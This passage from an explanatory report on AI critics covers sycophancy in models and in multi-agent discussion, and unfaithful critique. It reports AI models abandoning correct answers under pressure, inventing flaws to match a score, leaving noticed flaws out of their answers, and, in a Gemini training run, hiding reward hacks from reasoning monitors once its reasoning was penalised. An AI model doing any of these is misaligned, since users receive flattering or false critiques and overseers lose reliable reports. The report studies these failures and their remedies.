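| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

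With the short limit, the models often ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning, and the challenge looked useless or harmful. With the longer limit, they corrected many more mistakes, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. A test that allows only short replies can therefore make a model look sycophantic when, with a higher limit, it would have used the challenge to check its work.

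As with revision after a critique, whether a challenge improves accuracy depends on how often the model was right at first. If the model abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, accuracy rises only when the share of first answers that were right is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with longer replies, 66% of first answers were right, which is below the threshold of about 76%.

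The same reasoning applies to a critic's objections. If 15 of 100 objections were valid and the critic reconsidered them at Qwen3-4B's rates, a bare "Are you sure?" would make it withdraw about 37 invalid objections and 2 valid ones. If 90 were valid, it would withdraw about 4 invalid ones and 12 valid ones. The challenge could therefore be worthwhile for a critic that raises many invalid objections, but it would mostly remove good objections from a precise critic. These rates come from a model with only 4 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions, so the numbers for a real critic could be very different.

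Lee also found that OLMo-2 7B, another small model, opened 80% of its replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. Counting concessions would have greatly overstated how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

### When critics talk to each other

Some systems have several agents discuss a question and revise their answers after reading each other's. These discussions let any agent change its position, unlike the debates that Elasky and colleagues studied, where each side had to keep its own. An agent that has found a flaw may then drop its objection to agree with the others.

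Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, call one form of this failure "disagreement collapse". They consider the questions on which the agents initially disagree and at least one of them is right. The discussion collapses if it does not end with every agent giving the right answer. If *D* is the number of such questions and *U* the number that end in unanimous right answers, the collapse rate is

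1 − *U*/*D*.

If discussion turns 5 of 20 such disagreements into unanimous right answers, the rate is 75%. The other 15 include questions on which the agents still disagree, so a high rate does not always mean they agreed too readily.

The highest collapse rate, 86.36%, came from two copies of Llama 3.3 70B discussing common-sense questions without a judge. With three copies, the rate was 49.35%. The two copies' accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 85.0% for one copy working alone. The loss was small, probably because two copies of a model seldom disagree in the first place.

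Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score how sycophantic each agent's responses were, and told it to look for agents that changed their responses to match others. These scores correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers during disagreements. The two measures partly count the same events, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

Discussion between models sometimes raises accuracy and sometimes lowers it. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of discussion. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. On school arithmetic, it rose in six of the ten. The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two weaker Mistral models fell from 40%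 to 28%. A group with one of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same test. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since each run used only 100 questions.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. A critic that is the only one to notice a false premise would be in the same position.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of a second attempt. Ten copies of a small model answered each question and revised their answers twice. The copies read each other's reasoning in one condition, worked alone in another, and read reasoning about unrelated problems in a third. The questions were arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers and hard multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and accounting. The last two columns describe the discussion condition.

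| Model and task | Accuracy after discussion | After working alone | After unrelated reasoning | Agents adopting the majority answer | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 73.4% | 6.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 26.5% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 58.4% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 85.5% | 12.9% |
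| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 80.5% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 70.2% | 21.4% |

Models did better working alone than in discussion in every row, though the differences for Llama were not significant. Discussion also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Qwen did better after reading reasoning about a different problem than after reading its peers' reasoning about the problem it was solving.

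Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the damage to conformity, but the second row does not fit that explanation. Ministral lost the most accuracy on arithmetic even though it adopted the majority answer least often. They suggest that the extra text disrupted its reasoning, which would not be sycophancy. Adopting the majority answer can also be sensible, because the majority is often right.

On those arithmetic problems, at least one Ministral agent had the right answer 53% of the time, but the group chose it only 20.7% of the time. Unlike these groups, critics do not need to reach a consensus. One critic with the appointment log can refute the attendance figure, even if nine others approve the forecast. So it makes sense to collect each critic's objections before the critics see one another's, and to judge each objection on its evidence rather than by a vote.

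### What prompts and steering achieve

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their payoff. This did not significantly reduce how many right answers they abandoned, and in many cases they abandoned more. Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and the share of right answers it abandoned fell only from 7.9% to 7.3%.

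Another remedy, called steering, changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers find a pattern of activity that distinguishes cases where the model kept its answer from those where it gave in, and add that pattern as the model runs. At one strength, steering stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning any right answers, but it also cut the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy did not change. Lee did not let the model reason first in this test, so steering might work differently with full replies.

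Newer models show a similar trade-off. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, all somewhat behind the leading models of December 2026. The study added a claim about the answer to each question and changed only the claim's supposed source. Sonnet 5 adopted the claim 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time, respectively.

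Although Opus 5 looks much better when judged by the user's claims alone, half of these claims were correct and would have fixed a mistake, and Opus 5 usually ignored the correct ones even when they came from a trustworthy source. A critic that behaved this way would resist a manager's unsupported insistence but would also ignore the appointment log.

Prompts that warned these models against deferring to users also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources. The two drops correlated at 0.87, and at 0.90 for steering and prompts on smaller open models. Shapira and colleagues then removed the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers from each of two small models with billions of weights. The models deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources.

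Shapira and colleagues argue that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight, rather than trying to please the user. In one test, they told models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false claim influenced the models about as much as when the user would see the answer.

This explanation may not extend to overly positive feedback. The same team found no consistent evidence that such feedback depends on the same internal mechanism as deference on factual questions. A prompt that makes a critic hold to its answers could therefore leave its feedback just as generous. Anyone who adds such a prompt should test both the critic's feedback and whether it still changes its answers when given good evidence.

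### Where the tendency arises in training

If prompts and steering make models less responsive to evidence, changing their training might be a better remedy. Developers first train a base model to predict text. They then fine-tune it on example conversations and usually adjust it using judgements about which of two responses is better. Many researchers blame this last stage, called preference training, for sycophancy, because people often prefer responses that agree with them.

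Two studies from 2026 question that account by testing open models at successive stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied three tests of sycophancy to three families of small models. In every comparison, fine-tuning on conversations had already brought the model to at least 92% of the score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

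One of the tests measures validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice, so it is the closest of the three to a test of softened critique. In all three model families, the fine-tuned model scored 27 to 35 points higher than the base model. Preference training then changed the score by between −2.4 and +4.0 points. However, Isley and colleagues' experiment shows that a test like this also counts courtesy, which fine-tuning on polite conversations would naturally increase.

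Preference training could still be indirectly responsible. Some of the fine-tuning examples came from other AI models that had already gone through it, so the small models may have learned sycophancy by imitating them. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the developers of those models do not publish their full training methods.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of deference arise at different stages of training. Base models already shift their answers towards a claim that appears alongside the question, and give a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. The tendency to give up an answer after a user objects mostly appears later. When the user objected without giving a reason, most base models abandoned no more than 20% of their right answers. Released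 models abandoned more than half of the right answers they had held least firmly.

Again, preference training was not consistently the cause of this behaviour. In the Tülu 3 family, the behaviour was strongest after fine-tuning on conversations, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo-2, it increased at every stage of training.

The study also explains why counting changed answers can mislead. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%. Its lead, measured as the logarithm of their ratio, is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. If a user's claim changes the probabilities to 50% and 40%, the lead falls to about 0.2. The claim has reduced the lead by about 1.9 without changing the answer. The same reduction would have changed the answer of a model that started with 60% and 30%, a lead of about 0.7.

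Post-training increased the margin by which the models favored their top answers by a factor of two to twenty. As a result, they changed fewer answers in response to a claim in the question, even when the claim shifted that margin by the same amount. So a critic that rarely changes its verdict may be overconfident rather than independent.

The two studies' results for base models differ. In Yang and colleagues' test of pushback, base models gave way at rates of 59% to 78%, much higher than the results for the objection without a reason would suggest. Yang and colleagues used stronger rebuttals, including justifications and citations, which may account for the difference. Base models also produce many malformed replies, which makes their scores less reliable.

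How researchers record the final answer also affects the results. Yao, Parihar and colleagues recorded only the first letter of each answer, leaving no room for reasoning. When Lee also made OLMo-2 7B answer immediately, in a slightly different format, the model never changed its answer after a challenge. These experiments may therefore be a poor guide to critics that reason at length before replying.

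Yao, Parihar and colleagues suggest that a model should keep a firmly held answer when someone objects without giving a reason, trust credible sources more than discredited ones, and change its answer more readily when unsure. None of the 13 models they tested did all three, but each behaviour appeared in some of them. The researchers see no reason why one model could not combine all three, though they do not yet know which parts of training produce each behaviour.

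## Tests of unfaithful critique

Even when there is nobody to please, a critic can be unfaithful by misreporting the work, the evidence or its own reasons. At the clinic, a critic might object that the forecast multiplies 1,100 by 80% and gives 800, when the forecast gives 880. It might cite the appointment log as showing a fall in attendance, when the log shows a rise. Or it might reject the forecast because a trainee wrote it, but give attendance as the reason. The manager can catch the invented error by rereading the forecast, and the false citation by opening the log, but neither check would reveal the critic's prejudice against trainees.

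### Rewarding a critic for the right score

CriticGPT often invented bugs, and a poorly designed reward can teach a critic to invent flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen in a model trained to write and check mathematical proofs. That model is well behind the leading models of December 2026, but the problem does not depend on the model's age.

Their verifier reads a proof, lists the issues it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale. If *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s*′ is the verifier's, the verifier's reward was at first

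*R*_format × *R*_score, where *R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

*R*_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

Neither term depends on whether the listed issues exist. Suppose the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5 because it omits a minor detail. A verifier that reports a nonexistent division by zero and gives 0.5 earns the full reward of 1. A verifier that identifies the omission but treats it as fatal gives 0 and earns only 0.5, so training would favour the invented flaw. This weakness is confined to faulty proofs, because a verifier that invents a flaw in a perfect proof and lowers the score to match also lowers its own reward.

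Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification, which means checking the critique as well as the proof:

1. Train a first verifier with the reward above.
2. Have mathematicians score its analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the issues exist and justify the verifier's score.
3. Train a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and lists faults in the analysis before scoring it.
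4. Train the verifier again, with the meta-verifier's score as an extra term in the reward.

The new reward is

*R*_V = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta.

Because the terms multiply, an analysis that gets the score right for an imaginary reason earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives it 0.

On proofs set aside for validation, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained as accurate as before. However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the increase may therefore come from errors that the meta-verifier fails to detect. Ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence that the analyses improved.

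Shao and colleagues used the same idea to make the model more honest about its own proofs. When the model wrote and assessed a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward so that 76% depended on the proof and 24% on the assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof now receives 0.24 if it accurately explains what is wrong and nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

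Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and several meta-verifications then check every analysis that reports a problem. An analysis is confirmed if a majority of its meta-verifications uphold it. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided that enough of the analyses giving that score are confirmed. If no reported problem holds up, the proof gets 1. Any other proof is discarded or goes to a mathematician. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It depends on the idea that checking an objection is easier than finding one, which they say also held for their models.

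An alternative that needs no special training is to have a critic criticise its own critique. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared this with voting. A Qwen model judged each step of many solutions to mathematics problems. In one method, it criticised and revised its own judgements. In another, it judged each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. The researchers trained smaller models on the resulting labels and tested how well those models found the first wrong step in a solution.

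Both methods improved on a single round of judgements, but voting on each step worked best, raising the F1 score from 63.9 to 67.5. When the researchers labelled 75 solutions by hand, their labels matched the vote on 89% of steps and a single round on 76%. However, voting used far more computation than self-criticism, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better with equal computation.

Giving the Qwen model the correct final answer helped less than voting did, with an F1 of 66.4. According to Rahman and colleagues, the model relied too heavily on that answer. It marked sound steps as wrong when a solution ended with the wrong answer and accepted flawed steps when the answer was right. A critic that already knows a solution is wrong may therefore invent flaws to explain the error.

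### Detecting invented flaws in peer reviews

Meta-verification only works if the checker can recognise an invented flaw. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao et al., 2026) tested this ability on reviews of machine-learning papers. An AI model altered sentences in human-written reviews so that they no longer matched the reviewed paper, for example by changing a number or crediting a result to the wrong source. A statement counts as a hallucination if the reviewed paper contradicts it or does not support it, but opinions about the paper's importance do not count.

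Four programs designed for general fact-checking did barely better than chance at telling altered reviews from unaltered ones. GPT-5.2 detected 89% of the altered reviews, but its overall accuracy of 58% and precision of 55% imply that it also flagged nearly three-quarters of the unaltered ones. Its accuracy on single sentences was higher, at 80%.

Training on examples of altered reviews helped a great deal. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained this way, judged 90% of whole reviews and 94% of sentences correctly. Its results hardly changed when other AI models made the alterations, which suggests that it had not just learned to recognise one model's style.

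Real errors are much rarer than planted ones. In a study by Lin and colleagues, human annotators found 20 genuine hallucinations in 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. The trained detector caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the material without hallucinations. If these rates apply to whole reviews, the detector would have flagged about 270 reviews to find the 20 with hallucinations, a precision of around 7%.

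In a separate check of flagged reviews, Lin and colleagues found that some false alarms came from reviewers repeating an exaggerated claim from the paper under review. This is a particular problem for premise critique, because a critic usually has to restate a false premise before objecting to it. A detector that doesn't distinguish the critic's own claims from restated ones could flag the critic for the generator's mistake.

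The planted errors measure how well detectors work, and the 20 genuine errors come from reviews that the study treats as human-written, so neither result shows how often AI critics invent flaws.

### False alarms that were right

An objection that contradicts the answer key may be invented, or the answer key may be wrong. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found many cases where the answer key was wrong.

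One method rejects a proof if any of several checks reports an error. In the version that worked best, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops after any round that finds an error. On 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, a single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct solutions and caught about 66% of the faulty ones. With up to seven checks, it accepted 85.0% and caught 81.6%.

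The extra checks appeared to raise the false alarm rate from 8.3% to 15%. Huang and colleagues then read samples of these apparent false alarms and sorted them by what the model had found.

| Model | Total read | No real error | Minor error | Critical error in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

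Human graders had given all of these solutions full marks, and GPT-5-mini raised 15 apparent false alarms per 100 solutions. If the sample for GPT-5-mini is typical, 7 or 8 of those 15 identified a critical error that the graders had missed, and only 3 had no basis. The rest pointed to small slips, and whether they count as false alarms depends on how strict a verifier should be.

The samples are small, and Huang and colleagues were judging objections produced by their own method, but the models differed greatly. Nearly all of the small Qwen model's apparent false alarms were indeed mistaken, so a weak critic and a strong one can have similar false-alarm rates on a benchmark but differ greatly in what share of those alarms are actually wrong. All four models are less capable than the leading ones of December 2026, whose objections may deserve a second look even more often.

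Rejecting work after a single objection is risky when the critic often reports flaws that don't exist. If seven independent checks each reported a nonexistent flaw in 3% of sound proofs, this rule would reject 1 − 0.97⁷, or about 19%, of them. Shao and colleagues' labelling procedure reduces this risk by using other checks to confirm each analysis that reports a problem.

Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote on whether the proof is correct made almost no difference. Most checks miss a subtle error, so they outvote the one that finds it. If the vote is on the objection instead, the other checks only have to confirm an error that has already been pointed out.

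### Checking the critic's evidence

A critic can also support a reasonable concern with false evidence, as with the focus groups invented during GiveWell's red teaming. Checking a citation involves finding out whether the source exists, whether it contains what the critic attributes to it, and whether that supports the objection. A program can often settle the first two, but the third usually takes judgement.

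Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) automated part of this work in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*. They studied human reviews from NeurIPS 2021, where two separate committees had reviewed the same papers. For 101 papers, they had an AI model, Grok 4.5, check the reviewers' claims against the paper. To refute a claim, Grok had to quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper as evidence. A program then downgraded the verdict if the quotation wasn't in the paper. In one case, a reviewer said, with surprise, that a paper did not mention earlier work by de Haan and colleagues, but Grok quoted a sentence from the paper describing that work.

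A quotation cannot prove that something is missing, so the rule for upholding a claim was different. Grok could uphold only a claim that the paper omitted something, and only after searching for it under at least three terms. A correct criticism of a faulty calculation therefore could not be upheld.

Liu, Guo and colleagues classed 5,527 of the claims as concrete, meaning that the paper itself could settle them. Grok upheld 34.1% of these, refuted 18.2%, and could not reach a clear verdict on the rest.

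The 18.2% could be too high, because Grok read the final versions of the papers while the reviewers had read the submissions. Among refuted claims of all kinds, 89.1% alleged that something was missing, and the authors may have added the missing material after the review. The figure could also be too low, because a mistaken criticism counts as refuted only if Grok finds a passage that contradicts it. Grok got 48 of 50 answers right in a test with known answers, but the test covered only claims about omissions.

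These results are hard to reconcile with HalluPeer's. Grok refuted 1,164 claims, roughly 1.5 per review, while Lin and colleagues' annotators found about one hallucination per 58 reviews. The revised papers and different standards for what counts as an error probably explain some of this gap, but the estimates are more than 80 times apart, so nobody can say with confidence how often even human reviewers invent flaws.

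Grok refuted claims made by both committees about as often as claims made by only one, so agreement between reviewers could not replace checking. The area chairs' decision notes included 5.7% of the issues raised by one reviewer and 56.5% of those raised by three or more. Among issues with similar support, inclusion rates did not clearly differ between criticisms Grok had upheld and those it had refuted.

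The same quotation rule could apply to an AI critic. It would have to quote both the passage it attacks and its evidence, and a program would search for each quotation. The search takes little computation, and an invented quotation would fail however persuasive the critique sounded. But an exact quotation can still be misleading. For example, a critic could dispute a claim that attendance rose in September by quoting the clinic's annual report, which gives attendance as 80%. That figure is an annual average, so it can't show whether attendance changed during the year.

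Misuse of real evidence may be more common than invention. On RPCBench, the nine newer models distorted the supplied material or drew too much from it in an average of 22% of their responses, and used invented facts or outside information in 5%. The faithfulness scores are rough, but they suggest that someone should read the quoted passage in context, even after a program has found it.

A related problem is that AI-written research reports can contain factual errors. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine research systems from 2025 on 100 tasks each. An AI agent extracted statements containing details such as numbers, dates and names, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each statement right, wrong or unknown. It labelled 82.3% of the statements from Manus, the most accurate system, as right. The remaining 17.7% includes statements labelled unknown as well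 as those labelled wrong.

Manus also had the second-lowest score for report quality, 5.95 out of 10, so a more polished report is not necessarily more accurate. An AI critic that gathers evidence in the same way might make similar mistakes, though the test did not include critiques.

Wang, Wang and colleagues measured whether statements were true, not whether the cited sources supported them. The two can differ, since a citation may be irrelevant to a true statement or contain the same error as a false one. The researchers chose to check truth partly because checking only citations would have missed uncited statements. A critique needs both checks, because readers cannot verify an objection from a citation that does not support it, even if the objection is true.

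### Flaws that the critic noticed but left out

A critic can also misrepresent its own view of the work. Chen and colleagues measured one form of this, which they call critique suppression. It occurs when a model's written reasoning identifies a flaw but its answer doesn't mention one. The suppression rate is

(responses with a flaw noted in the reasoning but not in the answer) / (all responses with a flaw noted in the reasoning).

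Across 31,172 responses from the seven RPCBench models with readable reasoning, the rate was 26.9%. It ranged from 19.9% for GPT-5.5, which supplied readable reasoning for only some of its responses, to 30.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

When requests omitted necessary information, the models left the problem out of their answers in 73.2% of the cases where their reasoning had noted it, compared with 12.5% to 22.7% for the other groups of flaws. The very low detection rate for such requests therefore partly reflects a failure to report what the models had noticed. Chen and colleagues' counts imply that the models noted the missing information in their reasoning about 41% of the time but mentioned it in only about 11% of their answers. Across all kinds of flaw, about half of those that the seven models left out of their answers appeared in their reasoning.

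Some of these omissions were probably reasonable, since the 600-pound weight bench is a sensible recommendation even for a user who hasn't given a weight. A good critic also considers objections that it rejects for good reason, and the suppression rate includes those if the judges read them as identifying a flaw.

Other omissions may have been accidental, because some models may have reached the token limit before they could write a full answer. Among the tenth of responses with the longest reasoning, at least 44% of the flaws noted in the reasoning were missing from the answer. Among the tenth with the shortest reasoning, the figure could have been as low as 19%.

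Whatever the cause, a clinic manager who sees only the answer misses a warning that the critic produced in its reasoning. A second model could compare the reasoning with the answer and list any concerns missing from the answer, much as Chen and colleagues' judges did. The critic could also list each objection it considered and dropped, and give its reasons. The manager could then decide whether those reasons were good enough.

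### Why penalising the reasoning can backfire

An accident at Google illustrates the danger of training a critic until its reasoning contains nothing objectionable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on one of its latest models. The accident happened in a smaller training run that did not produce any released model, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

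The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program to pass the tests without solving the problem. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

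If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning could have concluded that hacking was declining. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although the evidence comes from only two runs.

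The experiment did not involve critique, but a similar penalty could affect a critic whose reasoning sometimes includes remarks like "The director wrote this, so I'll go easy." The critic might learn to stop writing such remarks while remaining just as lenient. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier avoids this particular risk because it grades the analysis the verifier presents, not the private reasoning before it.

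Reasoning is an imperfect record even without such a penalty. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. If a critic leaves a flaw out of both its reasoning and its answer, the suppression rate can't include it.

### A valid objection with a false explanation

An objection can be valid and well cited without being the critic's real reason for rejecting the work. Saunders and colleagues thought a critic might recognise a careless writer's style. Such a critic could reject the clinic's forecast because of its style, then search for a justification and find the rise in attendance in the appointment log. The critique would pass meta-verification, because the flaw exists and justifies the verdict.

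The critic's reason for checking the attendance log hardly matters to a manager deciding whether to hire a ninth clinician, because the recorded attendance is 90% either way and the manager can verify it.

The critic's motive matters when the manager relies on something nobody has checked, such as the critic's approval of another forecast. A critic that objects to trainees' work may overlook the same mistake in the director's. It may also search only for evidence against a trainee's forecast and leave out a survey suggesting that the effect of reminders fades. The critique would then mislead even though every citation was accurate. Correcting the attendance figure might not help either, because the critic's real objection would remain and it could find another reason to reject the forecast.

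The manager could look for a hidden reason by changing the evidence and the suspected influence separately. The manager could first give the critic a log in which attendance stays at 80% all year, and see whether the critic withdraws the objection and accepts the forecast. The manager could then restore the real log and replace the trainee's name with the director's. If the verdict changes with the name but not with the log, attendance was not the real reason. As in tests for sycophancy, the manager needs to repeat the comparison several times, and it can reveal only the influences that the manager thinks to test.
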